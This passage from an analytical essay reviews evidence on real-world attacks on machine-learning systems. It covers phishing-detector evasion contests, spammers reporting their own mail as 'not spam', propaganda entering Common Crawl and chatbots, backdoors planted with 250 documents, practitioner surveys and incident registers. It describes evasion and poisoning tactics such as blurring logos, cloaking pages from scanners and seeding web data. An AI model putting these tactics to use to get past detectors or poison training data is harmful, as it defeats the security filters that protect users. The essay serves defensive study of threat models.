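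Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. They used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, between 32 and about 1,000 per page. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and submitted their last entry on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. Counting every elapsed day, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant 12, a sevenfold difference (Apruzzese and colleagues put it at eightfold). But the winners had waited to see what other teams did, so they probably worked on far fewer than 42 days.

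Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries alone is a bad measure of how much effort an attack takes. The contest is weaker evidence that real attackers prefer expertise to computation, because its rules penalised queries. The winners had planned to build a surrogate model from the detectors' outputs, but gave up the idea when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred queries. A phisher who faces no penalty for queries might prefer the approach of the fourth-placed team, which automated its thousands of queries and probably needed little human effort to make them.

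### Why simple tricks are cheaper

A phisher can blur a logo in a minute without knowing which detector will check the page, and the same blurred logo may work against several companies' detectors. A disguise computed to fool a particular model requires either many queries to that model or a good surrogate for it, and it may stop working when the operator changes the model.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, argued in a 2022 online exchange quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the optimisation is "not the expensive part". He said it takes more effort to build a tool that produces many different attacks that share no feature defenders can recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them on a large scale. That is a vendor's prediction about its own work, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs to get only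 one file through. Earlier in the exchange, Battista Biggio, who researches attacks on machine learning, had argued that optimisation might still help find blind spots in complex products.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's experience with abuse, describes underground services that test malicious files against antivirus products, and others that disguise the files automatically and offer a warranty. A criminal can use these services to try one disguise after another until one works, which is a query attack without gradients. The providers can spread the engineering cost over many customers.

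Some successful tricks exploit the software around a classifier. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added a first attachment full of reputable web addresses, hoping the filter would take them into account even though the recipient never saw them.

Phishers can also keep the malicious page away from the classifier. According to Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026), they increasingly show a harmless page to automated scanners and the real one to victims, or block scanners completely. The classifier may correctly label the page it receives, so making it more resistant to altered images would not help. Researchers at Tokyo Metropolitan University therefore built a system that treats blank or inaccessible pages as suspicious and examines the infrastructure behind the address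 instead.

People who promote pornography on social media also prefer simple changes. They obscure part of an image but leave enough visible for customers to understand the offer. In 2019, researchers reported finding more than 4,000 such promotions among 4,042,690 images from popular platforms, or about one in 1,000. Sellers on shopping sites similarly choose words that appear to follow the rules but still convey a prohibited claim.

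More recent evidence from phishing agrees with the 2022 case study. In 2025, researchers who analysed 6,000 detection failures by hand reported that attackers used relatively simple strategies. Removing the logo, for example, defeats a detector that identifies a page's supposed owner by its logo. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and co-authors for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to avoid detection, but this repeats an older finding rather than reporting a new search for such attacks.

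### Spammers who reported their own mail as legitimate

Some attackers have tried to poison training data, although the theory section argued that easy evasion limits the effort they would put into it. Bursztein writes that the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Because the spammers wrote and reported the messages, they could try to control both the training inputs and the labels.

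This differs from NIST's account, which dates the attacks to around 2016. Bursztein worked at Google and wrote only months after the events, so his version is probably more reliable, unless NIST means an earlier series of attacks.

Bursztein doesn't say that any of the attempts succeeded. He recommends limiting how much each user can contribute to the training data and comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic. He also advises operators not to launch a classifier that fails on a carefully chosen set of test messages. These checks should catch poisoning that affects a lot of mail but could easily miss a backdoor that affects only messages with an unusual phrase.

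Attackers also use feedback to harm other people's content. Bursztein mentions a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, and a group that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. The CNN case may not be poisoning, because ratings can lower an app's rank without retraining any classifier. But evasion could not have achieved either attacker's goal.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

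Anyone can upload files to VirusTotal, and the antivirus companies connected to it can learn from them. Researchers uploaded test programs and found that antivirus engines were using them for detection within two weeks.

According to a case in AVID (2023), a public database of flaws in AI systems, McAfee researchers found an apparent attempt to poison the data used to train malware classifiers. They noticed that a group of ransomware samples had the same compile time, the recorded time at which a program was built. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original file into many variants. Some variants could not run, yet antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware family.

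The McAfee researchers therefore confirmed that doubtful samples had entered a shared service and been labeled as working ransomware. AVID classifies the case as poisoning but does not establish who uploaded the files or why. Someone testing which variants would escape detection might have uploaded a similar collection. The case also doesn't show that training on the files made any classifier less accurate. Laboratory work by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) suggests that an attacker could do more harm by adding small malicious patterns to harmless apps so that antivirus products mislabel them.

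### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day because users had led it to post racist tweets.

It is less clear how much of Tay's behaviour came from learning. Users could also tell it to repeat what they wrote, and a repeated sentence doesn't show that the model had changed. Tay also generated text instead of classifying it. The case confirms that hostile users will quickly exploit a system that learns from them in public, but it is weak evidence about how easily they could poison a classifier.

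### Propaganda in web archives

Recent concern about poisoning has focused on propaganda that language models might learn from the web. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched for its articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site has a directory that helps crawlers find its pages.

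A page in the archive may never reach a model, because developers remove duplicates and filter out material they consider poor. DFRLab tested what Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base had learned by giving it the opening sentence of known articles and checking whether it reproduced the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023.

| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
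|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Could not be tested, as most Pravda content was too recent |
| Article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A news site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Sites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty in the samples checked, because the crawler doesn't run the code that loads the text | No |
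| Press release from a Chinese state television channel | Present in readable form | Almost word for word |

The results confirm that a model can memorise state propaganda from the web. They don't show that the propaganda's authors were trying to influence the model, or that the model would repeat the claims when asked an ordinary question. DFRLab could find no trace of Doppelgänger's thousands of pages, so volume alone doesn't guarantee success.

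DFRLab says the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models on Russian foreign policy. It cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But that backdoor used a trigger that appeared nowhere in the clean data. On a well-known subject, the training data also contains thousands of accurate articles, so 250 false ones may be far too few to skew a model. That number could be more accurate for obscure claims that only the Pravda sites discuss.

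*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time, and describes this as infiltration of the chatbots' retrieved data. A chatbot that retrieves a false article while answering a question has received a bad input at inference time, even if its training data contains no propaganda. The chatbot's operator can fix this by blocking the website, but that would not remove anything the model had already learned.

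Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, running four separate sessions with each chatbot in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites, usually while disputing the claim or describing it as unverified. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the earlier audit for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

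All but a few of the 34 citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and find little evidence that anyone deliberately manipulated the models. But both explanations could be true, because a propagandist could choose subjects that nobody else covers. Thirteen questions in English are also too few to establish how often the tactic works.

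The network's purpose is also uncertain. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers who studied the network refer to its "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda, whereas DFRLab calls that intent almost certain. People may also spread the material without meaning to affect any model. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites, which gives the network's claims another possible route into training data.

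### Poisoning without a break-in

These attackers could all reach training data without breaking into a company's storage. Gmail accepted reports from its users, VirusTotal accepted files from anyone, Tay learned from strangers on Twitter, and Common Crawl copied public websites. The usual reason for leaving poisoning out of a threat model, that outsiders lack this access, did not apply in any of these cases.

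For products that learn from the public, there is much stronger evidence that attackers try poisoning than that it works. Google detected the Gmail campaigns, nobody has demonstrated damage from the ransomware variants, and the effect of the Pravda articles on trained models remains a prediction. The cases also provide little evidence about a classifier trained once on a private, carefully labelled collection.

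### Why successful poisoning is harder to notice

When a phishing page evades a filter, a victim or security analyst may report it. The operator can then examine the page and often see what its author changed. If poisoning caused the mistake, the page might look ordinary. The operator would probably record the miss, add the page to the training data, and never look for the older examples that had taught the filter to accept it.

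Apruzzese and colleagues argue that "evasion" should refer to the attacker's goal, since an attacker can use poisoning to get malicious content past a detector. Records of attacks can therefore be misleading. A person who reports a missed message knows that it got through, but usually can't tell whether someone had interfered with the classifier months earlier.

A small difference in detection rates has little effect on the recorded totals, but a large one can make the rarer kind of attack look more common. Suppose attackers evaded a group of classifiers 5,000 times and poisoned them 10,000 times. If defenders recognised one evasion in 100 and one poisoning in 10,000, they would record 50 evasions and one poisoning. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real detection rates.

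The poisoning that people notice is also likely to be unusually large or clumsy. Gmail's attackers submitted massive numbers of reports, the ransomware variants shared a compile time, and Tay posted its offensive messages in public. Someone who added a few correctly labelled examples to change how one future file is classified would leave much less evidence. DFRLab expects successful poisoning of language models to have "little chance of detection".

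Evasion, like poisoning, can go unnoticed, especially if scanners never see the malicious page and victims don't report it. A lack of visible poisoning isn't evidence that attackers are succeeding in secret. An operator who suspects a group of accounts can retrain the classifier without their contributions and check whether its decisions on the missed messages change. Outsiders can't run this test because they lack the training data and the records of who supplied it.

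## Surveys of practitioners and incident registers

Records of attacks depend on somebody noticing them, but a company should know who can access its models and data even if nobody has ever attacked it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about this access. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. Respondents who worked on several projects answered for one of them.

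### What outsiders can reach

Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not reach their training data, and 6.6% said outsiders could. The table compares this with the access that other attacks require.

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
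| Black-box evasion | Inputs and outputs, but not the model | 34.6% |

Black-box evasion was possible on about five times as many systems as direct poisoning and seven times as many as a backdoor. This is good evidence for the usual threat model, because it comes from people describing their own systems. But it supports only the black-box version, since attacks that require the model's parameters were possible on slightly fewer systems than backdoors were.

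The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders only submit inputs and see the outputs. The next most common, at 25.1%, gave them no access. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but showed them no outputs, so an attacker would have to rely on a surrogate model without feedback.

The survey probably understates how many deployed classifiers are open to evasion. Only 51.7% of respondents had models in production, and prototypes have no outside users. Respondents may also have taken "access" to mean a formal way of submitting queries. A bank might answer that outsiders can't query its fraud detector, even though every payment a fraudster makes is an input to it.

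Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at around 6%, which applies to shares near one half. For the 6.6% of respondents with open training data, about 18 people, the margin is roughly three percentage points either way. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between poisoning and evasion. However, the calculation assumes a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. A quarter of them left at least one of the four access questions unanswered.

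### How many queries companies allow

Companies tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. The last column of the table gives examples from the experiments described earlier, each in the lowest band that would allow it.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Surrogate trained on public data |
| Fewer than 100 | About 15.5% | Winning entry in the phishing contest (32 per page) |
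| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | RayS (328) |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | Random-direction gradient attack using all scores (11,600) |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | About 15.5% | Label-only attack of 2018 (2.7 million) |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

At least 24% of the systems would have allowed enough queries for RayS, compared with about 16% for the label-only attack of 2018. Researchers have greatly reduced query counts, but this has made relatively few additional systems vulnerable because few companies set intermediate limits. The next large group of systems is vulnerable only to attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. Of the 11 black-box evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier comparison, two needed fewer than 100 queries and eight needed between 100 and 1,000.

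An attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target an estimated 28.8% to 44.4% of the models. The lower figure counts only systems that allow at least 100 queries, and the upper one adds every system with a smaller limit. The upper figure exceeds the 39.5% of respondents who said that outsiders could query their model at all. Some respondents may have included queries by employees or clients when they gave a query limit.

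### Closed datasets filled from public sources

A company that gives nobody access to its training data may still have built it from material written by outsiders. Grosse and colleagues report that 47.1% of respondents with closed training data used no public sources. About 42% fall into the listed bands for the share of data taken from public sources, including 10% who took more than three-quarters of their data from them. The remaining 11% or so fall outside the listed bands.

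Across the whole sample, 30.3% used no public data and 20.7% didn't answer, so up to 49% used some. Public data includes official statistics and finished collections that a company downloaded years ago, which are harder for an attacker to alter than a web page or an expired domain. Counting every public source as access would therefore greatly overstate attackers' opportunities, and would make poisoning possible against more systems than black-box evasion. The true share of systems where poisoning is possible lies between 6.6% and 49%. This range can't be narrowed further from the survey because Grosse and colleagues don't know what checks companies ran on the public data.

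Grosse and colleagues also compare companies' use of public data with the share of training data that researchers assume an attacker can alter. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. At most 10.7% of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers study a rare situation.

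Their comparison misses some of the companies that are exposed and overstates how much data a single attacker can change. A company that takes 80% of its data from public sources is also exposed to an attack that needs 10%, and up to 30.3% of respondents took more than 30% of their data from such sources. But the public share is the most that all outsiders together could change. A single attacker controls much less, since $1,000 worth of expired domains covered only a fraction of 1% of the images in the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined. An attack that needs 10% of the data is therefore beyond most outsiders, even if the company collects everything from the web.

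Backdoors can work with far less poisoned data. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned examples, as in the experiments on language models, and a company trains on 100,000 examples. If 1% of the examples come from public sources, the attacker has to supply a quarter of the public ones, which somebody may notice, but if half do, the attacker's share falls to one in 200.

Attackers can also compromise a classifier through the pretrained model it is built on. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, seven times the share whose training data was directly open to outsiders. Only 24.3% used no outside models. These figures measure exposure, not the chance of an attack.

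Security doesn't seem to be why so many training sets are closed. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between respondents' knowledge of security or AI security and the access their systems allowed. They suggest that business models or application type may matter more. If so, a company could open its data for commercial reasons without anyone reconsidering the risk of poisoning. Companies with more AI experience did use somewhat less public data, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

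### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

Researchers have mostly studied evasion, but practitioners have reported more concern about poisoning. Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations in 2020, and poisoning was the organisations' largest concern, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). That paper's own survey of 139 practitioners also found that poisoning caused the most concern. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes the same mismatch, with most research on evasion and most worry about poisoning and model theft. It reviews earlier literature, though, so it doesn't show that opinions stayed the same until 2025.

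Even the most feared attacks on AI systems worry practitioners less than ordinary security problems do. Before mentioning any specific attack, Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work. Ordinary problems, such as controlling who can log in, came up 35 times, compared with seven for poisoning, three for evasion and one for model theft. Only 17.2% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely. Concern was also low in practice among the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed. Raff and colleagues report that only six of them were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

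In the 2022 survey, 24 respondents (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. Their descriptions reveal how little of this was machine learning's own problem:

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Missing or too vague to classify | 9 |

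Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third involved job applicants who sent in many applications to find out what worked. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other described a partner company's employees who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

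Excluding the two doubtful cases leaves one evasion and two poisonings, far too few to show which attack is more common. The labellers still matter because respondents in the later survey could have truthfully described such a training set as closed to outsiders.

The count of evasions is probably too low as well. Later in the questionnaire, one respondent described users who tested comments to see which triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had learned. This is a manual query attack, but the respondent reported it under a question about a privacy attack. Up to 35 of the 139 respondents were academics with no industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack on a product.

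*When Your AI Becomes a Target*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, covers 32 AI security incidents, combining earlier reports with newly collected ones. Many of the incidents happened because someone ignored established good practice in security or privacy.

### Why people worry about an attack they haven't seen

In the 2022 survey, practitioners who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about every attack, including poisoning. Those who had seen one of their systems circumvented were not significantly more worried about any of them, so experience doesn't explain the concern about poisoning. Knowledge may cause the worry, or worried people may read more about the subject. In either case, published research seems to influence practitioners' opinions more than incidents do. Research on poisoning often assumes the attacker has generous access.

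Worrying about a rare attack can also be reasonable if the damage would be severe. Respondents who considered poisoning relevant cited wrong business decisions, financial loss and biased models.

Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said, much as most threat models assume, that nobody outside could reach the data (14 mentions). Nine people said that the attack didn't apply to their use of AI. Those who took it seriously most often said that it was relevant to their own application. For example, one used AI for security, and another received data from many users. A high average level of concern may therefore combine justified worry at exposed companies with little worry at the others.

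People may also underrate evasion because they don't think of it as an attack. Six respondents agreed that evasion was relevant but described it as something other than a security problem, such as overfitting. A reworded scam that gets past a filter looks like a reason to improve the filter, while a problem with the training data can sound like a crime even when the cause is innocent. One respondent recalled "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a new malware detector performed worse than the previous version. The training data had contained too many examples from one malware family because someone had misconfigured a filter.

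A company that has recorded no poisoning can't be sure that none has taken place. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and spread so evenly on both sides that the researchers considered them uninformative and left them out of the analysis. Respondents were most likely guessing.

Appel cites a 2021 study by Boenisch and others in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about, including evasion and poisoning. These practitioners may not recognise either kind of attack and are unlikely to report poisoning.

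### Case reviews and public registers

In a 2023 preprint, Raff and colleagues examined eight reported real-world attacks and found no poisoning by a black-box or grey-box attacker. They also point out that Wang and others identified no real-life example in their 2022 survey of poisoning research.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues describe an adversarial attack as one in which the attacker uses machine learning to trick the victim's model. They regard the manipulation of Tay as "non-adversarial from a ML perspective", because ordinary people did it by hand. Their definition also excludes spammers who falsely report their own mail as legitimate and phishers who blur a logo. It is useful for deciding whether a company needs a robust model, but less useful for finding out whether attackers tamper with training data, because it leaves out the clearest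 cases in which they have tried.

Eight cases are also too few to establish how common poisoning is. Even if they had been a random sample of all attacks, finding no poisoning among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with poisoning making up as much as 31% of attacks. They were not a random sample, because Raff and colleagues chose the most prominent cases they could find.

Public registers contain many more cases, but they were not designed to measure how common each attack is. The best-known register for attacks on AI is *ATLAS*, which the US research organisation MITRE bases on real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. It therefore lists criminals' attacks alongside researchers' exercises. In October 2021, for example, MITRE added two case studies, "Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps" and "Confusing Antimalware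 Neural Networks" (MITRE, 2021). Counting by title would give one attack on training and one at inference time, without showing whether any criminal had used either.

The MITRE ATLAS register has grown quickly, from 13 case studies when it opened in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 33 by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November 2025, and an undated page from the training company EC-Council gives 57. Much of the recent work has little to do with classifiers. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a joint project with companies contributed more than 20 case studies and expanded coverage of language models and of AI agents, which take actions with little human supervision.

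MITRE has also begun to grade each technique by the evidence behind its use. The grade "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Visitors to the website can now filter techniques by grade, which makes it easier to separate laboratory work from more mature threats. But the grades don't show how often attackers have used each technique or how much damage they did. A single case can matter more than dozens of exercises, and one case study involved losses of over $77 million from an attack on the face recognition system of a foreign tax authority, according to MITRE.

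Other registers are larger but less specific. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare nine of them in a revision with figures for July 2026:

| Register | Entries |
|---|---|
| OECD AI incidents monitor | More than 16,600 |
| Huntr | More than 2,300 |
| AI Risk Database | More than 2,000 |
| AVID | More than 1,500 |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,500 |
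| Political deepfakes database | 200 |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 |
| Collection by Grosse and colleagues | 32 |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 |

The figure for ATLAS is probably out of date, since MITRE had already counted 33 case studies ten months earlier. Several of the largest registers also include ethical failures with no attacker, so readers can infer little about security from their size. Most take their cases from news articles rather than victims' reports. Journalists can write about a chatbot that posts insults or a scam that reaches thousands of people, but they can't inspect a training set. Bieringer and colleagues list only one of the nine registers, the collection by Grosse and colleagues, as using anonymous reports, which a company might be more willing to submit.

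Bieringer and colleagues expect more first-hand reports once laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting mandatory. But the totals will depend on how an incident is defined. The researchers propose that an AI security incident must lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. A disguised phishing page that cost a customer money would meet that definition, but the spammers' attempts to poison Gmail's filter would meet it only if somebody could show that they had worked.
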